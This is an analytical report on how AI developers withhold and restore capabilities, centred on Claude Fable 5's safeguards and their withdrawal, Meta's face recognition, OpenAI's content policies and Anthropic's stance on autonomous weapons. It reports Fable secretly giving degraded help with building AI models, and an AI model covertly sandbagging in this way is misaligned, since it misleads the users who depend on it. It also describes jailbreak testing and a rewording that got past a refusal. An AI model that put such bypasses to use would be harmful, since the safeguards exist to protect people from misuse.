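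Anthropic launched its safeguards a week after the June 2 post, which is a short time to develop something nobody had. It cannot have started from nothing on June 2, since it later said that it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch and that outsiders had been testing the safeguards for weeks. Anthropic may also have met its condition partly by giving up precision for the time being. In the June 2 post, it described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise enough to separate attackers from defenders, but the safeguards it launched were deliberately imprecise and blocked many harmless requests. That choice is defensible because false alarms mostly inconvenience customers, while missed attacks harm other people.

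The restriction had also given defenders a head start, though much of their work was unfinished. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic had made the release depend on safeguards, not on getting the flaws fixed first, so the unfinished repairs did not rule out a June release. It also expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

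### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched the same day for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic left Fable's hacking ability intact but added safeguards to keep the public from using it.

The main part of that barrier is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and answers. SC Media reports that they check hacking requests in two stages. The first looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and the second makes the final decision about anything the first flags. The classifiers pass the hacking requests they detect, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tell the user. They do the same when someone seems to be collecting Fable's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions involved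 a switch.

Hacking is difficult to separate from defense, because both begin by finding flaws in software. Anthropic later published the categories it uses:

| Kind of request | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk, but used by professionals | Turning a flaw into a working attack | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
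| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow |

Anthropic blocks some requests in the low-risk category to leave what it calls a safety margin. A request must look clearly safe to be allowed, so an attacker who narrowly evades the classifiers should get only fairly harmless output.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can split a dangerous task into many innocent-looking requests, and staff need records to see the pattern. Customers lose some privacy as a result, although the company promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it.

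Because the model still has the capability, the safety of the release depends on these layers continuing to work. Someone who found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards across many kinds of dangerous task, could do most of what the Glasswing partners can do. But ordinary customers lose very little under this design, which is a large advantage over releasing a weaker model. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable took a day to make a code change that would have taken a team more than two months.

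Anthropic has acknowledged that one of Fable's safeguards was a mistake. At launch, the company had Fable give worse help with building advanced AI models without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile." Anthropic had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Fortune (2026), it apologized within a day or so and made the restriction visible. Hidden limits make readiness harder to judge because neither users nor outside testers can tell whether a poor answer is due to the model's ability or a safeguard.

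### What the tests before launch found

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks in Fable, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable individual harmful requests, some using techniques from a set of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of them. Anthropic's own automated attacker sometimes succeeded, but only at simple tasks such as encrypting files on a server.

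The least reassuring result came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, which made progress toward a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. The result deserves more weight than the short window suggests, because a skilled team that makes partial progress quickly may succeed with more time. Even a long run of failed attacks is informative only about attackers like the testers. Anthropic didn't say how close AISI came to a universal jailbreak.

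Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to find that its staff could catch them before anyone used them widely. This is sensible for a model that runs on Anthropic's own servers. To assess it, outsiders would need to know how long a jailbreak takes to find and how long Anthropic takes to notice one, but the launch announcement gave neither figure.

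Anthropic also decided for itself that the results were good enough. AISI, the US government and several private organizations took part in the testing, but testers who reported a weakness had no power to delay the launch, and Anthropic had not announced in advance what result would delay it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that the company had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months.

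### How dangerous was Mythos Preview?

People disagree about the release partly because they disagree about the original hold. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a skeptic who thought it "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* put the chance that people had exaggerated its abilities at 50/50.

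*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours, it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

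Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most thorough outside review. Its researchers combined about fifteen tests, mostly of a model's ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. They were less sure that it was much better at finding flaws. Glasswing partners had found far more flaws than usual, but they also had up to $100 million in free usage for the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the project's leader saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

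These findings support a hold, though perhaps a less dramatic one than Anthropic's announcement implied. Of the two skills, building attacks is the more dangerous to release because defenders need it less. Critics of both decisions tend to miss that the findings also affect how risky the June release of Fable was. If Mythos was overhyped, Anthropic deprived people of a useful tool in April but took less risk in releasing Fable. If Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said, the April decision was right and Fable's safeguards had to be very good.

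### The withdrawal on June 12

Three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

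The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company had received only verbal evidence. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, adds that the report raised concern in the White House about China's access to Mythos 5.

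Most of what is public about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it sound minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the code.

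Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who said Anthropic was not paying her, gave a similar account in an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. She said Fable refused to review some deliberately flawed code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took some further steps by hand. She considered this normal defensive work.

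The government still had some reason to worry. If a change of wording got past one block within three days of launch, a determined attacker might find wordings that got past others. Anthropic answered that the request fell within its safety margin, where it blocks requests that are probably harmless, so getting past that block did not mean getting near the dangerous capabilities. That answer is persuasive about the Amazon finding but gives less assurance about what else might be possible, and AISI's partial success was already a reason for some doubt.

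The order was poorly suited to the problem in any case. It did not cover American criminals, who could use a jailbreak just as well as foreign ones. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to fix software, even though they were allowed to use the capabilities that the jailbreak supposedly exposed. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

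### What changed before July 1

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal.

Anthropic had since trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic reported that the department's testing center had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

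Either the old safeguards were already that strong and the evidence for withdrawing Fable was thin, or they weren't and a patch for one technique was thin evidence for bringing it back. The patch also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The promises may have mattered more than the patch, because the government could use them for every later model.

Anthropic and its partners then drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, so that developers and governments could agree on when to act. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing is rated 0, and the other factors aren't scored. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored 0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

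This test measures marginal risk, so the rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been serious, whereas one that reveals it today would rate 0 because every scanner can find it. That rating is right for a flaw people have had years to fix, but a new, unfixed flaw is just as dangerous when a rival's model can find it too.

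### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

By the time Fable returned, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit access to its new GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI had planned a broad release and had shown officials the models' capabilities beforehand. At their request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It made the models generally available in July.

Officials acted against Fable because of a specific, if minor, report, whereas OpenAI described no comparable fault in GPT-5.6 and said it had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards. Free Press Journal reports that officials wanted a limited launch while they worked out how to evaluate advanced models under a recent executive order. A short pause for testing can be justified without a known fault, because testing may find one. But it is hard to say what the GPT-5.6 preview established,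 because neither OpenAI nor officials had announced a standard that the models had to meet before the wider release.

OpenAI agreed but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated", while OpenAI called it a request. Given what had happened to Anthropic about two weeks earlier, a developer might have seen little difference between a request and a mandate.

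### What later use showed

Fable's first months showed most clearly that its safeguards blocked too much. After the model returned, users complained that it would not answer basic biology questions and that it restricted more of their programming. On August 7 Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms were among those who benefited. The 85% figure does not measure whether the safeguards still catch dangerous requests.

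The evidence on misuse is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and attempted biological misuse. It shows that people try to use Claude for serious harm and that Anthropic catches some of them. But it can't show whether the June decision increased harm, because it covers Claude models in general, begins six months before Fable's launch, and includes only misuse that Anthropic detected.

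In October 2026, Anthropic turned its emergency restriction into a standing system with three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its models with fewer blocks. The tiers cover Claude Mythos 5.1 and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The Glasswing partners moved into one of these tiers. OpenAI has a similar system for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios.

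These arrangements differ from the GPT-5.6 preview, which gave selected partners early access to models that everyone got within weeks, and even more from GPT-2, whose last stage removed every restriction. Security teams in Anthropic's program get help that the company does not intend ever to give the public. Anyone can now pay to use a Mythos-class model, but Anthropic still withholds the use that worried it in April, building attacks on other people's software, from everyone it has not vetted.

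## What became of particular uses that AI companies had refused?

AI companies have also refused particular uses of products they otherwise offer widely. Meta stopped recognizing faces on Facebook in 2021, brought face recognition back for narrower purposes in 2024, and has since worked on glasses that could name the people a wearer meets. OpenAI lifted most of its limits on pictures of real people. It also announced erotica for adults, then put the plan aside. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and lost government business over it.

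### Facebook's face recognition, shut down and partly restored

Facebook used to recognize people in photos and videos to suggest whom to tag. In November 2021, Meta announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates, the numerical descriptions it used for matching. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), then Meta's vice president for AI, cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not claim that the system made too many mistakes or mention lawsuits, although Meta had settled one over the tagging feature for $650 million that year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*.

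The shutdown made Facebook's automatic photo descriptions less useful to blind users. The descriptions had named people in about 4% of photos, but now they could give the number of people but not their names. Pesenti acknowledged the loss but wanted Meta to move from broad identification to authentication. Authentication compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, while identification searches a database to find whose face it is. Pesenti said Meta would keep working on narrow uses, such as recovering a locked account, and would be public about the intended use of any future application.

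Much of what Meta brought back in October 2024 therefore fell within exceptions it had already announced. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) describes two uses. People who have lost access to an account can upload a video selfie, which software compares with the account's profile pictures. When Meta suspects an ad is a scam using a celebrity's image, it compares the face in the ad with the celebrity's profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta determines that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad. The company says it deletes the facial data after each comparison.

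Meta extended these measures to Britain, the European Union and South Korea in 2025, after talking to regulators. Public figures in Britain and the EU have to opt in, whereas in the countries where the measures began, Meta enrolled them and let them opt out. By September 2025 the system covered nearly 500,000 public figures, and Meta was starting to use it against accounts impersonating them. Meta's help page, *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*, gives the same main purposes, reducing scams and confirming identity.

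Meta says that face recognition more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads it caught in testing. It also says that user reports of such ads, as a share of ads shown, fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. The first figure is better evidence that face recognition helps, because the fall in user reports followed several measures at once. People may also report fewer scams if the fakes become more convincing.

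Neither figure measures how often the software matches the wrong face. This matters little for ads, since Meta checks only those it already suspects, and an advertiser loses one ad if the match is wrong. It matters more for account recovery, where a false match could give a stranger access to someone's account. Meta expects video selfies to be harder to abuse than uploaded identity documents, but gave no error rates for either.

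### Glasses that name people

Meta considered adding face recognition to its first Ray-Ban smart glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea over technical and ethical concerns. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the company returned to the idea in early 2025 under the internal name Name Tag. The glasses would identify someone in view, and Meta's AI assistant would tell the wearer about them. Meta was still deciding whom the glasses should recognize, and the options included people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform and strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram.

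An internal memo from May 2025 acknowledged that the feature carried "safety and privacy risks." It proposed offering the glasses first to people at a conference for the blind, which Meta did not do that year, and then to the public. It also described the political turmoil in the United States as an advantage, because groups likely to attack Meta "would have their resources focused on other concerns." Launching at such a time does nothing to protect the people in front of the glasses, and it makes critics less likely to expose a problem in time for Meta to fix it.

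Meta had also weakened its internal privacy reviews in January 2025, when it limited how long they could take and gave privacy staff less influence over releases, according to the same report.

Three US senators wrote to Meta in March 2026 to demand transparency about its plan to add face recognition to its smart glasses. They accepted that the technology might help blind people but questioned Meta's record on privacy, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In April, more than 70 advocacy groups told Meta to scrap the feature, warning that stalkers could use it to identify strangers. Meta replied that its competitors offered this type of product but it did not, in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta's smart glasses contain code*.

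By then much of the software was already on people's phones. On June 4 WIRED reported that Meta had built large parts of Name Tag into the glasses' companion app as early as January. People had installed the app on more than 50 million phones. Meta had not switched the feature on, but its code described a process with four steps:

1. The app turns each face the glasses capture into a template, or faceprint.
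2. It compares the faceprint with a database stored on the user's phone.
3. If it finds a match, it alerts the wearer.
4. If it finds none, it crops the picture of the face and stores it for later processing.

The next day, Meta released a version of the app with nearly all of this code removed. A spokesman, Ryan Daniels, said that nothing had shipped to consumers, that Meta had made no final decision and that it was not building "a central face database." According to Gizmodo's *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*, Andy Stone, the head of communications, complained that WIRED had not said until its fourth paragraph that the feature was not enabled. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reports that he also called the feature purely exploratory.

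Meta did not identify a factual error, though Stone had a point about emphasis, since companies build many things they never release. The company also declined to answer ten questions from WIRED, including how long the app would keep the faces of people it didn't recognize and whether it would ever send them to Meta's servers. Putting the code on millions of phones without telling their owners is hard to reconcile with Pesenti's 2021 promise of openness.

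In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring facial recognition for its glasses after removing the code (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He said that blind people most often ask Meta for a way to know who is in the room, and that veterans with brain injuries want help remembering whom they are talking to. These are good reasons to build the product, and helping blind people this way would restore a benefit that Meta withdrew in 2021. He also said that blind users want to recognize people they know, not to search a global database.

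Limiting the glasses to naming friends would remove much of the danger. Most sighted people can already recognize their friends, so the glasses would tell a stalker little, whereas glasses that name anyone with a public Instagram account could tell him who a stranger on the train is. Building that broader feature into the glasses would add to the existing risk because it would take no skill to use, and Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Meta could point out that two Harvard students already identified strangers on the Boston subway in 2024 using its glasses and PimEyes, a commercial face search tool, but the students had to assemble that system themselves.

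Even a version that recognized only friends would have to scan everyone in view to find them. Facebook's old system recognized only people who had opted in, but passers-by can't consent to a scan they don't notice. Mario Trujillo, a lawyer at the digital rights group EFF, saw no liability while the feature was unreleased, but asked how Meta would get consent from people who don't use it.

A trial with blind volunteers could show how often the glasses name the right person and whether that helps, but not whether bystanders are safe. To show that, Meta would have to let outsiders confirm that the app immediately discards every face it doesn't recognize. The June code did not immediately discard all such faces.

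Meta also faces a proposed class action over how it built the system. The plaintiffs allege that Meta extracted biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos (Kimery, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, 2026) and took millions of pictures without consent (The News International, *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos*, 2026).

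### OpenAI and pictures of real people

When OpenAI gave selected users its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it refused most realistic pictures of real people. It barred users from uploading realistic faces and tried to block likenesses of public figures, because it feared deepfakes. In September it let users upload and edit photos of people who had consented. OpenAI attributed the change to better safeguards, specifically improved filters against sexual, political and violent images.

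OpenAI continued to refuse requests for images of public figures by name, including in DALL-E 3 in 2023. In March 2025 it dropped this rule for adult public figures when it built a new image generator into ChatGPT. Public figures could ask OpenAI to exclude them. The company still prohibited sexual deepfakes and kept stricter rules for images of children.

Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behavior, defended the change in an essay that month. She argued that blanket refusals also block satire and education, and that the company should try to prevent specific real-world harms. She did not think AI lab employees should decide what other people may create or which people are famous enough to need protection.

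The argument has some merit, because a cartoon of a president is very different from a faked photograph of a crime, and a rule against both is crude. But Jang was mainly defending a new standard, not reporting that the risk had fallen. The new generator made more convincing pictures than DALL-E 2, so its deceptive pictures could do more damage. Filtering also can't account for where a picture will be posted. The same image of a politician under arrest might be an obvious joke on one website and be mistaken for news on another.

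OpenAI published tests of how well its safeguards blocked prohibited images. Those tests could not measure what people did with the images the safeguards allowed. To find out, OpenAI could ask independent reviewers to examine a random sample of realistic images of public figures and trace how people used the ones that spread.

Letting people opt out also puts the work on them, since they have to know about the tool and object to it. In September 2025, OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with its video app Sora, which required a living person's permission before others could use their likeness. Historical figures had no such protection at first, and within weeks OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones.

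OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They do not rule out pictures of public figures, but they make the user responsible for not deceiving anyone with them.

### OpenAI, mental health and erotica

OpenAI tightened its restrictions on emotional conversations in 2025. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI then added parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models it considered better at handling them.

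On October 14, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. He said it had now mitigated the serious problems and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." He also said it would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. In November, OpenAI released a model with a warmer tone and more choice of personality.

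Altman's post contained no evidence, but two weeks later OpenAI published some. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and estimated that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations. In a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

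By that measure, failures fell by about three-fifths, to 9%. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But many people are at risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. The experts who graded the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard itself was uncertain.

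Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times that the company should prove its claim by publishing regular figures on these problems. Regular figures would be more informative than a single comparison, because a later model could lose the improvement. Outcomes matter too, because a reply can satisfy a panel of clinicians without helping the person who reads it.

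None of this evidence showed that the models were ready for erotica. A model that responds well to someone in crisis might still lead lonely users to become attached to a sexual companion, and its user might be a child. An age check was meant to be the main safeguard for children. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out software that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the hours of use. If the estimate is uncertain, the software applies the restrictions for minors, and adults can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

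If the software mistook a teenager for an adult, the teenager would get the erotica, which is much worse than the inconvenience to an adult mistaken for a teenager. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the software had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time.

OpenAI could reduce that number by requiring proof of age from everyone who wants erotica, as Altman seemed to promise with the phrase "verified adults". Adults would then have to give up some privacy. A developer could test such a check by having teenagers try to get past it, including with a parent's documents or account.

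OpenAI missed the December launch. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, then gave the first quarter of 2026 as the target. In early March the company postponed the launch again without setting a date, saying it had more urgent work, and later that month the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Journal had also reported that OpenAI's own advisers on well-being opposed the plan. The later hold looks more careful than the original promise, because Altman had announced a release month before the age check was good enough.

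### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the US Defense Department when the two got into a dispute in early 2026 over whether the department could use it for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

In a statement on February 26, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the oversight they would need did not exist. He had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

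Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where it was legal, this was because the law had not caught up with AI. A capable model can combine scattered records of someone's movements, purchases and browsing into a picture of their whole life. As with police face recognition, better reliability would not answer this objection, though it would answer much of his objection to autonomous weapons. The refusal to allow surveillance was therefore much closer to permanent than the refusal to allow autonomous weapons.

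The department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

The department was reasonably concerned about control. Voters cannot remove a supplier as they can a government, and a commander cannot renegotiate a contract in the middle of a battle. But a system may not be ready for a lawful use, and its developer may know more than the customer about how it fails. US military policy also does not ban full autonomy. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which can allow weapons that choose their own targets. The contract the department wanted could therefore have permitted fully autonomous weapons, even though the department said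 it did not intend to use the system for them.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage US systems. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement with his department. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published wording on weapons applied only where law or department policy required human control, so a change in policy could weaken that restriction.

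Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under another law. Anthropic, which had not given up either refusal, therefore remained shut out of Defense Department contracts while the case continued, though other agencies could use its models.

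### What could show that an autonomous weapon is ready?

A test would have to start with a particular weapon and setting. Ships already carry guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which are fast, distinctive and rarely close to civilians. Choosing which people to attack in a city is much harder, and success at shooting down missiles would be poor evidence of how well a system could do it.

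The more civilians there are nearby, the lower the error rate would also have to be. Suppose a weapon watches a road where 100 of every 10,000 vehicles are military, and it classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It attacks 99 military vehicles and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so half of its attacks are on civilians. To reduce that share to about one attack in 100, the weapon would have to misclassify no more than about one civilian vehicle in 10,000. By the earlier rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent encounters with civilian vehicles and no mistaken attack.

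Testers could safely collect some of those encounters by running the software silently alongside human operators. They would then need to establish what each vehicle really was, since the operators make mistakes too. Comparing error rates would show whether the software does better than the operators it would replace. But testers still wouldn't know how the software copes with an enemy who changes tactics in response to it, for instance by disguising military trucks as ambulances.

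The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons already calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. For a language model, those tests should include people trying to mislead it with false reports or hidden instructions. A whole campaign of such attempts might count as only one trial, as it does in tests of AI models' safeguards.

Weapons that run the same model also share its faults. A tired soldier may misjudge one car, but a fault in a model could cause a thousand drones to make the same mistake within minutes, even if its average error rate is low. The developer would need to initially limit how many weapons run the same software, and to prove that a commander can stop them even when the enemy is jamming communications.

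Much of this evidence would be secret, so the public would have to depend on evaluators who have clearance and are independent of both the supplier and the commanders who want the weapon. Amodei's statement gave no error rate that Anthropic would accept, and the department published no test results for Claude in this role, so outsiders could not tell how far the model was from being ready.

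## Do reversals follow safety gains or commercial pressure?

Anthropic kept its refusal on autonomous weapons even though it lost government business, so pressure does not always lead a developer to reverse a hold. When a developer does reverse one, it usually has both better technology and more to gain than before. To tell which mattered more, outsiders need evidence that would differ depending on the answer.

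### What each explanation predicts

If safety gains drive reversals, four things should be true:

- The developer set its condition for release before it saw the results.
- Results improved on the measure that caused the hold. A company that worried about misidentifying Black women should now make fewer errors on Black women, whatever has happened to its average.
- The use it permits stays within what it tested.
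- It retreats when new evidence is bad.

If pressure drives reversals, they should follow a rival's launch, a need for revenue or a change in politics. The developer's reasons or standards should also shift, as when a company withholds a capability because of errors and later offers it citing demand.

None of these tests is decisive. A developer can set a condition in advance that is easy to meet, and a careful developer may have to replace a standard that measured the wrong thing. Timing is probably the weakest evidence, because AI labs release models so often that almost any date falls soon after a rival's launch. A voluntary retreat is more informative because it costs the developer money.

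| Case | Did it set a condition first? | Did results improve on the measure behind the hold? | Does the use stay within its tests? | Did it retreat on bad evidence? | Signs of pressure or shifting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, police face comparison | Partly: it wanted rules from Congress but never said which | Unknown: it had not given NIST its software | No return to police use | No return to retreat from | Protests and campaigning came before the pause |
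| Axon, body cameras | Yes: its board wanted accuracy, equal performance and local consent | Unknown: no published error rates | Yes so far: a trial without live alerts | Unknown: the trial report was still due in April 2026 | Its new reasons include police demand and polls |
| Essex Police, camera vans | None known | Unclear: no false matches since the return, but too few faces to show a change | Unclear: no known independent test of the updated software | Yes: it stopped on the day of its third false alert in nine days | None documented |
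| Meta, glasses that name people | None known | Unknown: no published tests | No release yet | It removed code after press coverage, not after a bad test | A memo saw an advantage in critics being busy elsewhere |
| Waymo, freeways | Unknown: it keeps its targets private | No: cars entered closures again after the fix | Unknown: it does not publish how many closures it tested | Yes, twice, the second time under a California order | Unknown |
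| OpenAI, GPT-2 | No: it never said which finding would stop the release | No: later versions were more convincing | Partly: partners studied it, but nobody controls published weights | Impossible once the weights were public | Other developers had made similar models |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Partly: it named the safeguards but no pass mark | Mostly: no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, though one team made progress | Mostly: safeguards block the hacking it had worried about | Unknown: the government forced the withdrawal | It expected rivals to catch up within a year |

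On these tests, other developers' models contributed more to GPT-2's full release than any safety gain did. No public evidence suggests that Meta revived its plans because of a safety gain, and Amazon has not lifted its pause on police use. The other four cases are less clear.

#### Axon

Axon's small trial fits the safety explanation, and Smith still cites accuracy, the original reason for returning, along with newer ones. Axon's next steps will be stronger evidence. Commercial pressure will be the better explanation if Axon sells cameras with live alerts without publishing error rates for different groups, and the worse one if the rates are poor and Axon stops.

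#### Essex Police

A police force has no product to sell, but it wants arrests, and its supplier wants a satisfied customer. The force's decision to stop on the day of a false alert fits the safety explanation well. It is harder to tell why the force resumed without an independent test of the updated software.

#### Waymo

Waymo returned to freeways with a fix that failed. Outsiders can't tell whether this was an honest mistake or a rushed return, partly because Waymo hasn't published the target its corrected software had to meet. If the software met a target set in advance, that target was too low. Commercial pressure probably played a part if Waymo loosened the target to return sooner.

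#### Claude Fable 5

The launch came one week after Anthropic last said it lacked the safeguards. That could mean a team finished on schedule or that the company had a launch date to keep.

The safeguards' imprecision is equally ambiguous evidence. A company that cared only about sales would have avoided imprecise safeguards because they annoy customers, but a company in a hurry might accept them to launch sooner. A written record of what test result would have delayed the launch would be better evidence.

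### What safety frameworks allow when a rival goes first

Several AI labs publish safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Three leading labs' frameworks include provisions about rivals, whose launches would be irrelevant if only safety gains could justify a release.

| Developer and date | What a rival's behavior can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability | It must confirm the rival's release, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
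| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Its judgment that the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable | It weighs the rival's safeguards with other factors, with no duty to announce this or to stay ahead of the rival |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it commits to delay a highly capable model | It commits to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

OpenAI's written conditions are the strictest. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full *Preparedness Framework v2* adds that OpenAI must share information to support its claim that it is still more protective.

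However, the same document also lets rivals' releases influence OpenAI's ordinary review. When an internal group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments," among other factors. A rival's careless release could therefore make a borderline model acceptable without OpenAI having to invoke the clause that requires it to tell the public.

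Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is more permissive. The company reasons that if similar models have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low." It does not apply this reasoning when judging how to deploy models that could automate AI research. But for every kind of dangerous capability, the company may consider its protection against theft adequate if it matches what others use for similar models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement overall but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

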